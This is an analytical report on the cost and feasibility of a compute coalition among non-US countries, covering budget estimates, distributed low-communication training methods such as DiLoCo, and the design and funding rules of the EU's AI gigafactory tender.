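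| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Electricity subsidies and payments to host regions, industries and people whom the project harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, including compensation for shares they give up |
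| Temporary computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and the takeover of public supercomputers |
| Acquisitions | $25 billion | Teams, data and technology from existing AI companies |
| Energy | $13 billion | $3 billion for running costs, $10 billion for power plants and the grid |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion | AI programmers from other developers for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

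The three million Blackwell chips, which account for more than half of the total, equal about 7.5 million H100s in computing power. That is about 70 times as much as the seven follower clusters have and around half of all the AI compute operating in the world at the end of 2025. Leicht chose the number of chips to match the expansion that one large American developer has already scheduled. That scale is realistic, since the outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

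The price is plausible too. By Leicht's figures, the project would cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $32 billion at New Carlisle. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports $35 billion in financing for a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. Leicht allows for a premium because the coalition would have little experience and would be buying in a crowded market. The American sites also use custom chips instead of Nvidia's. Per unit of computing power, Leicht's project is cheaper, at about $38,000 per H100-equivalent against $50,000 at New Carlisle, because Blackwell chips do more work per watt than the older Amazon chips there.

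Some of the smaller items also don't add up. Leicht budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The $3 billion budgeted for the running cost of energy looks too low. Data centres using 5.5 gigawatts around the clock consume about 48 terawatt-hours a year, which costs $3.4 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, so the money would last less than a year at full capacity. These errors are a few billion dollars each and partly cancel out.

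The project would have to rely on temporary computing until its own data centres opened. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays xAI, $25 billion would last 20 months. The money would rent several times as many chips as the seven follower clusters contain, if someone had that many available.

The $80 billion for political compensation is the most uncertain item because it depends on how voters react rather than on suppliers' prices. It is also larger than the whole staff budget. Leicht openly calls it a package of bribes, though governments have considered many of the payments anyway. Without it, the project would cost a little over $400 billion but would risk opposition from people who live near the new data centres or lose work to AI.

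Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. That is around half a per cent of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, and less than a fifth of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. The followers could clearly afford such a project, but they have mobilised only a tiny amount by comparison so far.

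Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This is almost twice Leicht's $500 billion budget, but much of it will pay for inference for customers, which a coalition would not need at first. If Anthropic divided its computing equally between customers and R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, about $450 billion would go to R&D, close to Leicht's total. The actual division could be quite different, and the commitments may not all fall within four years. Still, the comparison suggests that $500 billion is not an exaggerated price for trying to match a single leading company.

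### Could efficient training lower the bill?

Abecassis and colleagues hope that followers can manage with less compute, and they base this hope on efficient developers such as DeepSeek. Leicht accepts that the final training run of a Chinese model in 2025 may have cost only a few million dollars, but includes in the total cost the experiments and the coding agents that a developer's own researchers use.

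Denain and Wu's research supports Leicht on this point. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations the final training runs of the companies' published models took, converted these into dollars using typical chip prices and efficiency, and compared the results with the disclosed totals. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

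| Company | R&D compute spending, one year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

So the full cost of R&D compute is somewhere between four and ten times the cost of final runs. The exact multiple is uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate within a wide range. Without that model, the share would be about 12%.

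The totals, however, support Abecassis and colleagues. Even with experiments included, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai, yet Z.ai has stayed fairly close behind. In October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, 6–7 months behind the best closed models. For general capabilities, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months. Z.ai may well have spent much more on GLM-5.3 than it did in 2024 and 2025. But a coalition content to remain several months behind would probably need billions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions.

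The choice of goal therefore matters more than the choice of training method. Leicht's $500 billion is the cost of matching the leader, while the low Chinese budgets are evidence of what it costs to follow. Those budgets don't show that a developer could reach the frontier first, or stay there, with so little money.

Followers need less compute partly because the leader has already run experiments to find out what works. Denain and Wu describe several ways other developers benefit, including published research, rumours and distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and Leicht expects it to become harder as American developers and the US government keep the best models to themselves. Followers would then most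 need a model of their own, and they would have to run more of the experiments themselves to build it.

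## Can machines in many countries train one model?

The seven follower clusters could repeat Grok 4's training run only if they worked as a single machine. With conventional training methods and ordinary long-distance links, their chips would spend almost all their time waiting for data. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train with hundreds of times less communication, but have so far used them only on fairly small models.

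### Why a sum of chips is not one computer

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the requirement at 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameters, the calculated changes to them and the records that training software keeps from earlier steps. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, while an Nvidia B200 chip holds about 0.2 terabytes. More than 80 chips have to share a single copy of the model and pass partial results to one another many times in every training step.

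Those chips need extremely fast links, because poor communication can waste most of a machine's computing power even inside one building. On JUPITER, a chip can send 150 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its group of four, but only about 25 to chips elsewhere in the machine. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the engineers preparing the EUROPA model there, under a EuroHPC award, at first processed only 90 tokens per second per chip. They reached about 1,300 after rewriting the software to communicate less, use memory better and keep computing while data was in transit.

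To use more chips than one copy of the model needs, developers run several copies at once. This is called data parallelism, and each step works as follows:

1. Every copy starts with the same parameters.
2. Each copy processes different data and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change it to reduce the error.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
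4. Every copy applies the same averaged change, so all of them are identical again.

A coalition could put one or more complete copies of the model at each site, so that only gradients would have to cross borders. But a gradient has one number for every parameter in the model. For a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, that is 2 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so one exchange takes 160 seconds.

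Suppose the run needs 250,000 steps and each step needs 10 seconds of computing. The computing would take 29 days, but the exchanges would add 463 more, leaving the chips idle 94% of the time. The coalition could solve this by buying faster links or by exchanging less often.

### Buying faster links

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run on 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters. Each training step takes about five seconds to compute, and exchanging data between sites may add at most 5%, or 250 milliseconds.

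Capacity is a bigger problem than distance. Signals take only 24 milliseconds to travel round this network, but neighbouring sites need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 60,000 times as fast as the 100-gigabit link. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. European governments that can afford several large data centres can also afford to connect them, although they would need permits in every country along the route.

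Training a model across an ocean is harder. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 terabits per second, about a thirtieth of what the 72-trillion-parameter model would need. But for a trillion-parameter model, a tenth of MAREA's capacity would cut the exchange to 0.8 seconds, which is tolerable if each training step takes ten seconds. If Canada and Europe could lease that much capacity, they could in principle train a model of that size together by conventional means.

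Companies already train single models across separate sites, though over shorter distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested the same approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

### Exchanging less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the best-known method for training over slow links. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Training proceeds in rounds:

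1. Every site receives the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps, for instance 500, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

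If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, M is the number of sites and θₘ is the model at site m after its local steps, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ). DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. The model therefore moves further in directions that recur from round to round. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging, which subtracts Δ from θ.

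With an exchange every 500 steps, the trillion-parameter run would need 500 exchanges instead of 250,000. The exchanges would take 22 hours in total instead of 463 days, and the chips would be idle about 3% of the time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) showed how to hide most of the remaining delay by sending the model in parts while the chips keep working. In the example, 500 local steps take 5,000 seconds. Sending 2 terabytes in that time requires a link of only 3.2 gigabits per second, or 0.8 if the sites compress each number from 16 bits to 4. Many research institutes have connections that fast.

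Communicating less makes training less efficient, because the sites' models drift apart between exchanges and their changes no longer fit together perfectly. In the original experiment, eight sites did as well as conventional training while communicating 500 times less. But *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. From these, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the efficiency loss keeps growing at that rate, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much compute as a single cluster, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

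In the latest tests by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, models trained on eight separate groups of chips scored about the same on standard benchmarks as conventionally trained ones, at every size tested up to 9 billion parameters (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). These results may be compatible with a modest loss of efficiency, which benchmark averages are too noisy to reveal. The team also acknowledges that Acker and colleagues got worse models from their own version of DiLoCo.

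### The largest runs so far

The evidence comes from large companies that spread training over several of their own clusters and from communities that train a model together over the internet, two kinds of project that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes. A coalition of governments would have large sites, like the companies, but many owners, like the communities.

| Run | Model | Machines | Efficiency | Quality |
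|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | Chips computing 82% of the time | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 groups, most with 8 B200s | Chips computing 94.5% of the time | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion parameters | Four American regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional exchange | 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training (Gemma 4 models) |
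| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 computers, most with consumer chips | 63% of an H100 cluster's | Slightly worse than a conventional run |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%, so INTELLECT-1 performed very poorly on it. The groups of machines training it worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging results.

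Covenant-72B is the largest of these models. Its participants trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, between exchanges of results, and each exchange took 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues explain in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits each, which reduced the data by a factor of more than 146. Participants stored what they left out and added it to later rounds.

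The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%), a 2023 model trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. That is good evidence that infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges don't ruin a model of this size. But the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Its roughly 160 chips had the computing power of about 400 H100s, and the seven follower clusters have 270 times as much. Nobody has published a low-communication run near that scale.

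The Google test is closer to what a coalition would do, because it connected professional data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports link speeds of 2–5 gigabits per second between regions, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for conventional training. However, one company owned all the machines, wrote the software and designed the chips.

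### How far could this scale?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their organisers can find enough chips this decade. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which finished later, did not go beyond the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations that Epoch AI had already counted.

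Epoch AI bases its upper limits on other networks of volunteers and small investors. Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth around $30 billion, which would buy a data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the total used to train Grok 4.

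These limits matter less to governments, which can buy chips with public money instead of recruiting volunteers. They depend more on Epoch AI's technical conclusion that slow connections probably won't prevent much larger runs. That conclusion relies on combining several techniques that researchers have mostly tested separately, and Epoch AI warns that some may fail at scale.

Leading developers can use the same techniques. Google developed most of the DiLoCo methods and has far more chips, so better ways to connect distant sites could help it as much as they help any coalition.

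### What better algorithms leave unsolved

Different chips need different software. Meta uses Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own designs to save money and avoid depending on one supplier, but its systems had been built around Nvidia's. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's end-to-end effort to make AMD chips train models well. The paper has 58 authors, and a coalition with several types of chip would need a similar team to use them all efficiently.

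Low-communication training lets each site use its own type of chip. Google trained a small model on groups of chips from two generations of its own hardware, and the slowest groups were at least 18% slower than the fastest. The groups did useful work 84% of the time when they all waited for the slowest. When the software instead waited only briefly before combining whatever results had arrived, the groups never had to stop, and the model was about as good.

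Very small sites are still hardly worth including. JUPITER and Mistral's cluster provide more than half of the computing power of the seven follower clusters, while SK Telecom's and E2E Networks' provide about 2% each. Each small site would have to store and exchange the whole model but would add very little computing power. Giving each site only part of the model to train might avoid this problem. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with each of four machines responsible for about 2.5 billion parameters.

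Equipment failures, by contrast, are a reason to separate the sites. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. In conventional training, one broken chip can stop all the others. The original DiLoCo also makes every site wait for the rest at the end of a round, but Google's newer version doesn't. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so a chip broke about every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue with fewer chips.

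Scheduling depends on the owners of the machines. Hundreds of research projects share JUPITER, and a training run needs a large part of a machine for weeks or months. Covenant-72B's organisers had to change their training schedule halfway through because fewer participants joined than expected. But Google found that sites can usefully join for part of a run. It kept four groups of chips working throughout and temporarily increased the number to 16, which shortened the run by 38% without making the model worse. A coalition could do the same if a few members committed their machines full time and others joined when they had spare capacity.

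The open research project Marin has a scheduler that can find computing time anywhere in the world, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Yet it chose a single cluster for its largest run, a three-month effort to train a 535-billion-parameter model. This suggests engineers who can use scattered machines still prefer one site for their most important work.

Each additional site weakens security. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model's parameters, so a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. A dishonest participant could also send harmful changes to the model. Covenant-72B's organisers checked for this by measuring whether a sample of each participant's changes improved the model, and they limited how much any single participant could alter it.

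Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, addresses theft by dividing the model's layers among the participants, so that none of them has all the parameters. Governments that don't fully trust one another might like this. But the layers have to pass data to each other continually, though Pluralis has compressed this data about a hundredfold. The method is also unproven for models much larger than 8.6 billion parameters.

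### Work that is easier to spread

A coalition can benefit from scattered machines without training one model across borders. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The attempts are independent, so any site with a copy of the model can generate them. Each site needs a new copy from time to time but can keep working with one that is a few updates old.

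INTELLECT-2, a project to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, collected attempts from more than 800 machines. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. The two groups can also use different types of chip. Anthropic generates attempts on Amazon's Trainium chips. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) says that until recently these chips were better suited to running models than to research on training them.

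Experiments are also easy to divide among sites, as long as each experiment fits at one site. This could matter more than the final training run, which uses only a small share of R&D compute. Generating artificial training data and answering users' questions can be done independently at separate sites. All this work requires a secure copy of the model at each site, but it needs only modest connections between sites and loses little when one drops out.

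### One site or shared machines?

A coalition that hasn't yet bought its chips should put them in one place if it can get enough electricity there. It would avoid the losses of low-communication training, need only one engineering team and have only one site to guard. Epoch AI adds that a single campus is safer because future training methods might need more communication. Finding enough power in one place could be difficult for a project as large as Leicht's, at 5–6 gigawatts. The next best choice would be a few large sites linked by dedicated fibre. The Center for Future Generations' plan for one to five compute hubs would fit this well if its members paid for the connections from the start.

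Pooling existing machines makes most sense for reinforcement learning, experiments and inference. It could also work for training a model some way behind the frontier, if two or three of the largest sites committed most of their chips for several months and every member trusted those sites with the parameters. The coalition would first need to show that the method works with tens of thousands of chips. JUPITER and Mistral's cluster would be natural places to test it, since they are in neighbouring countries and together have about 37,000 chips.

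## What has Europe's gigafactory programme shown so far?

The EU's AI gigafactory programme is the largest attempt yet by follower states to buy computing power together. Each site would have at least three to four times the capacity of the JUPITER supercomputer, so a developer could train a large model there without splitting the run between countries. The programme also tests whether governments can agree on money, locations and contracts. Almost two years after the European Commission announced it, EuroHPC has not yet chosen anyone to build a site.

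### From five sites to seven

The gigafactory programme began in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, the European Commission's €200 billion investment plan. The Commission wanted a €20 billion initiative to build three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). In a presentation from the same period, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking described sites that would train models with tens of trillions of parameters.

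By the closing date of 20 June 2025, companies and cities had sent the Commission 76 non-binding expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. BeBeez named Vienna, Prague and the Spanish town of Mora la Nova among the early candidates.

EuroHPC then needed new legal powers, which it gained when Council Regulation 2026/150 took effect on 20 January 2026. Governments also had to sign an agreement to buy computing time jointly. EuroHPC said in its published FAQ that it planned to open the call for bids in February 2026 or later, and it opened the call on 30 July. Eighteen of the EU's 27 members signed the agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Austria and the Netherlands are not on its list, although both had candidate sites in 2025.

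By the time the call opened, the number of sites had risen to seven and the public money had halved. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion but ended up with €10 billion, including national contributions. Public money per site therefore fell from at least €4 billion to about €1.4 billion.

### How the money works

The EU and its member states do not pay for construction. They promise to buy computing time from sites that private investors build, in the following steps, which EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out:

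1. A consortium of companies, investors and sometimes public bodies bids to build and run a site.
2. If it wins, EuroHPC signs a contract on behalf of the EU and the host country to buy a share of the site's computing time.
3. The consortium has up to 18 months to get the first chips working and pass a technical audit.
4. The public buyers then pay in instalments over five years.
5. If the next EU budget includes money for the programme, EuroHPC signs further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

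The EU may spend at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. That cost includes chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and the initial software, but not the building, the land or the running costs. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's payment, so public buyers together cover about a third of that cost. Each site also has a fixed limit in euros, which depends on its size.

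| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum capacity, second phase | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
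| Minimum power, second phase | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Participating countries | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Latest deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Agence Europe is the source for the countries in each lot. It also lists eight "contributing countries" for the medium sites: Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden.

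The EU has firmly committed only its first-phase funding, which adds up to €1 billion for seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to settle. If the states match the EU's €5 billion, public funding would reach €10 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion, which brings the total to the widely quoted €30 billion.

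Suppose a consortium builds a large site for €5 billion, the upper end of EuroHPC's rough estimate of the minimum cost. It spends €4 billion of this on computing equipment, including €1.6 billion in the first phase.

- **First phase:** 17% of €1.6 billion is €272 million, but the limit for a large site is €200 million. The EU pays €200 million and the host country matches it, so the consortium receives €80 million a year for five years.
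- **Second phase:** 17% of the full €4 billion is €680 million. The EU can therefore pay up to €480 million more, which the host country again matches.
- **Total:** The public buyers pay €1.36 billion, which is 34% of the equipment cost and 27% of the cost of the whole site.

The consortium has to recover the remaining €3.64 billion, plus running costs, from other customers. If the next EU budget includes no money for the programme, the consortium's guaranteed income is €400 million, a quarter of what it spent on equipment in the first phase.

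The example also suggests that the EU could spend less than its headline €5 billion. To qualify for the full €1 billion of EU money, a large site would need €5.9 billion of computing equipment, which is more than EuroHPC estimates an entire site would cost. Only a consortium that built well above the minimum would receive the full €1 billion.

EuroHPC originally planned to let bidders choose between public purchases of computing time and an upfront public contribution to the equipment cost. The final call offers only the purchases. Taxpayers therefore pay nothing for a site that never works, but the project is harder to finance because the consortium has to borrow or raise the money for the equipment years before the public buyers have paid for their share.

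### How many chips?

EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) gives minimums of 25,000 and 40,000 advanced chips per site. According to the tender specifications, these apply to the first phase, and only the three large sites must have at least 100,000 after they expand. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives 100,000 as the minimum for every site.

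The seven sites together must therefore have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. New Carlisle already has about 700,000. A medium site could open with only slightly more computing power than JUPITER and less than Mistral already has in France.

These figures also measure performance, not numbers of chips. EuroHPC counts one of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, as 7.27 H100s, so a large site could meet its full minimum with about 13,800 of them. The five sites that the *Blueprint* expected would have equalled about 1.25 million H100s with Blackwell chips, more than twice the current minimum for all seven sites. Using the new minimum lowers the followers' present and planned total from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 1.4 million.

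Even 600,000 H100-equivalents is probably a little high. EuroHPC's formula gives 22.5% of the weight to calculations with four-bit numbers, which are less useful for training than for running finished models. Recent chips do these calculations very quickly, so the formula counts a B200, a Blackwell chip, as 3.2 H100s. Based on the B200's speed in ordinary training calculations, it would count as 2.5. At that rate, seven sites full of B200s would have about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

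However, consortia can build more than the minimum, and bids earn more points for size up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 200,000 for a large one. If every winner built that much, the total would be 1 million. The power requirement also leaves room for more chips. EuroHPC's list includes an AMD chip that uses 2.5 kilowatts and counts as 6.8 H100s. A large site could reach its minimum with 14,700 of these chips, drawing about 37 megawatts. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, the site would use only about half of its required 150 megawatts.

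But bidders have little incentive to use the spare power. Doubling a large site from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents adds only 5 points to a bid's final score, which is out of 100, and brings no public money beyond the fixed limit. A consortium would add the chips mainly if it expected private customers to rent them.

### Why the deadlines moved

Bidders originally had until 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. None of the 76 expressions of interest from 2025 had therefore become a bid yet. This is only weak evidence that nobody was interested, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for such a complicated contract have little reason to submit early.

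On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept the 3 December deadline for large sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed more time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also discarded every draft and completed bid in its system, so bidders for both sizes had to submit theirs again.

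National budgets matter because EuroHPC cannot choose a site unless its host country has firmly promised to match the EU's first-phase funding. As of the June information session, EuroHPC planned to make those promises binding six weeks before bids closed, which under the original deadline would have been 1 October, two months after the call opened. A company in a country that had not yet committed could spend months on a bid that had no chance of winning.

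The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, predicted this problem in March. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) warned that countries with finished 2026 budgets would struggle to find the money in time. The forum asked EuroHPC to let governments spread out their contributions. It also noted that governments hoping to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund had to sign contracts by June 2026. The call opened a month later, so some countries may have lost that source of funding.

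The postponements annoyed at least one likely bidder. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, is already building a data centre near Prague that it could expand into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who handles the company's bid, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that Europe needed action instead of more paperwork. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for its planned bid at Sines, but the head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce named bureaucracy as German investors' main concern about it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

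Deutsche Telekom has a more basic objection. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that its chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for taking part because the tender left too little prospect of keeping a gigafactory busy. Yet the company's existing AI data centre in Munich is sold out, and it is spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips there. If the new chips are as fast as the current 10,000 Blackwells, Munich will have about 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than a large gigafactory needs for its first phase. Telekom evidently sees enough demand to expand in steps, but not enough to commit to a site several times larger.

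It is not yet clear how many consortia bid for the large sites by 3 December, or whether EuroHPC kept to that deadline. The number of bids will be the best evidence so far of whether the programme's terms are good enough for private investors. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, around the middle of 2028. The leading developers will have grown further by then. The medium sites will probably open later, because their bids are now due 12 weeks after the original deadline.

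### Foreign cloud companies as customers

The most serious criticism of the design concerns who will use the sites. The core of each gigafactory must meet strict sovereignty conditions. A company controlled from within the EU must lead the project, qualified staff must run the critical systems from EU territory, and the site's own data must stay under EU law. But a large "anchor customer", whose long-term contract helps finance the site, can run its own services there outside those conditions. EuroHPC specifically allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to be anchor customers.

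Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the customers most able to make such large sites profitable are probably the same companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the ordinary European data centre market, where operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because a contract with one of them brings a faster return. It also objects that the EU is betting on a particular kind of AI. European companies and researchers might not need such large sites, and building them in advance steers development towards models that do.

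The European AI Forum had asked EuroHPC for stricter rules that would reject consortia dominated by foreign hyperscalers and give European users priority for computing time. The requirement for an EU-controlled leader partly meets the first request. On the second, EuroHPC asks bidders only for a plan to widen their customer base within Europe over time.

EuroHPC defends the exemption by arguing that large cloud companies can help a site open sooner and make money, particularly in the first phase, and that other customers can follow. The operator must still screen all of the site's users, including a cloud company's own customers. A board of public representatives must also approve any agreement with a non-EU organisation that might threaten European security or autonomy.

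Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". In a June report, the Commission had warned that reliance on foreign cloud providers could interrupt important services and expose data to other governments. Letting those providers rent much of a site is hard to reconcile with that warning. The exemption may still be the only way to get some sites built, given Telekom's doubts about demand. A chip that Microsoft rents in Portugal would at least be in Europe and available to someone else when the contract ended, but until then it would add nothing to the computing power that European governments can use.

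Sovereignty counts for little in the scoring once a bid has met the basic conditions. The category that includes strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty accounts for only 6% of the final score, although EuroHPC rejects any bid that does badly in it. Price counts for 25% and the strength of the business plan for 20%. A consortium with a reliable American customer could therefore beat one with a more independent but riskier plan.

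Whichever customers the gigafactories serve, their independence is also limited because the most advanced chips will still come from American companies (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

### What the programme actually pools

The gigafactories are a fairly loose form of joint buying. Governments share a contract, a method for comparing prices and the EU's own €1 billion, but the chips belong to separate projects and there is no joint developer to use them.

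Most of the national money also stays in the country that provides it. In its answers before the call, EuroHPC said that a government has to support only the site in its own country. If EuroHPC chooses no site there, the government owes nothing, though it can still buy computing time elsewhere. Germany's commitment therefore does not automatically help build a larger site in Spain, even if Spain has the better bid. The eight countries contributing to the medium sites come closer to pooling, because EuroHPC lets several states jointly provide the matching money for one project.

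The rules also encourage consortia to spread their chips. A project may have sites in several countries, provided one site eventually reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC can give extra credit to such a bid for strengthening more national or regional AI industries. It then divides the EU's money between the sites, either equally or in proportion to their chips. Spreading the chips gives more countries a reason to take part, but having them in one place is better for training a large model.

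With 600,000 H100-equivalents at one site, a developer could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 24 days. A large gigafactory of the minimum size would need almost five months. Putting all that compute at one site would require at least 930 megawatts there, based on EuroHPC's minimum power figures, and 17 of the 18 governments would have to pay for a site in another country. The eight contributing countries have already accepted something similar on a smaller scale, but the other ten are offering money for sites at home. The seven-site design may therefore be close to the most concentrated one these governments would accept, though it is far from the best for competing with a frontier leader.

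### Could one developer train a frontier model there?

A large gigafactory could match Grok 4's 2025 training run in five months, or in about six if the site used B200s and the lower estimate of their speed is right. In the first phase, with 40,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take a year.

Training a 10-trillion-parameter model, the kind EuroHPC described in 2025, on 100 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁷ operations if the model used all its parameters for every token. A large site of the minimum size would need almost five years to do this. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and if this one used a tenth, the run would take about six months. The original goal is therefore still possible for some designs, but only if one developer has the entire site to itself.

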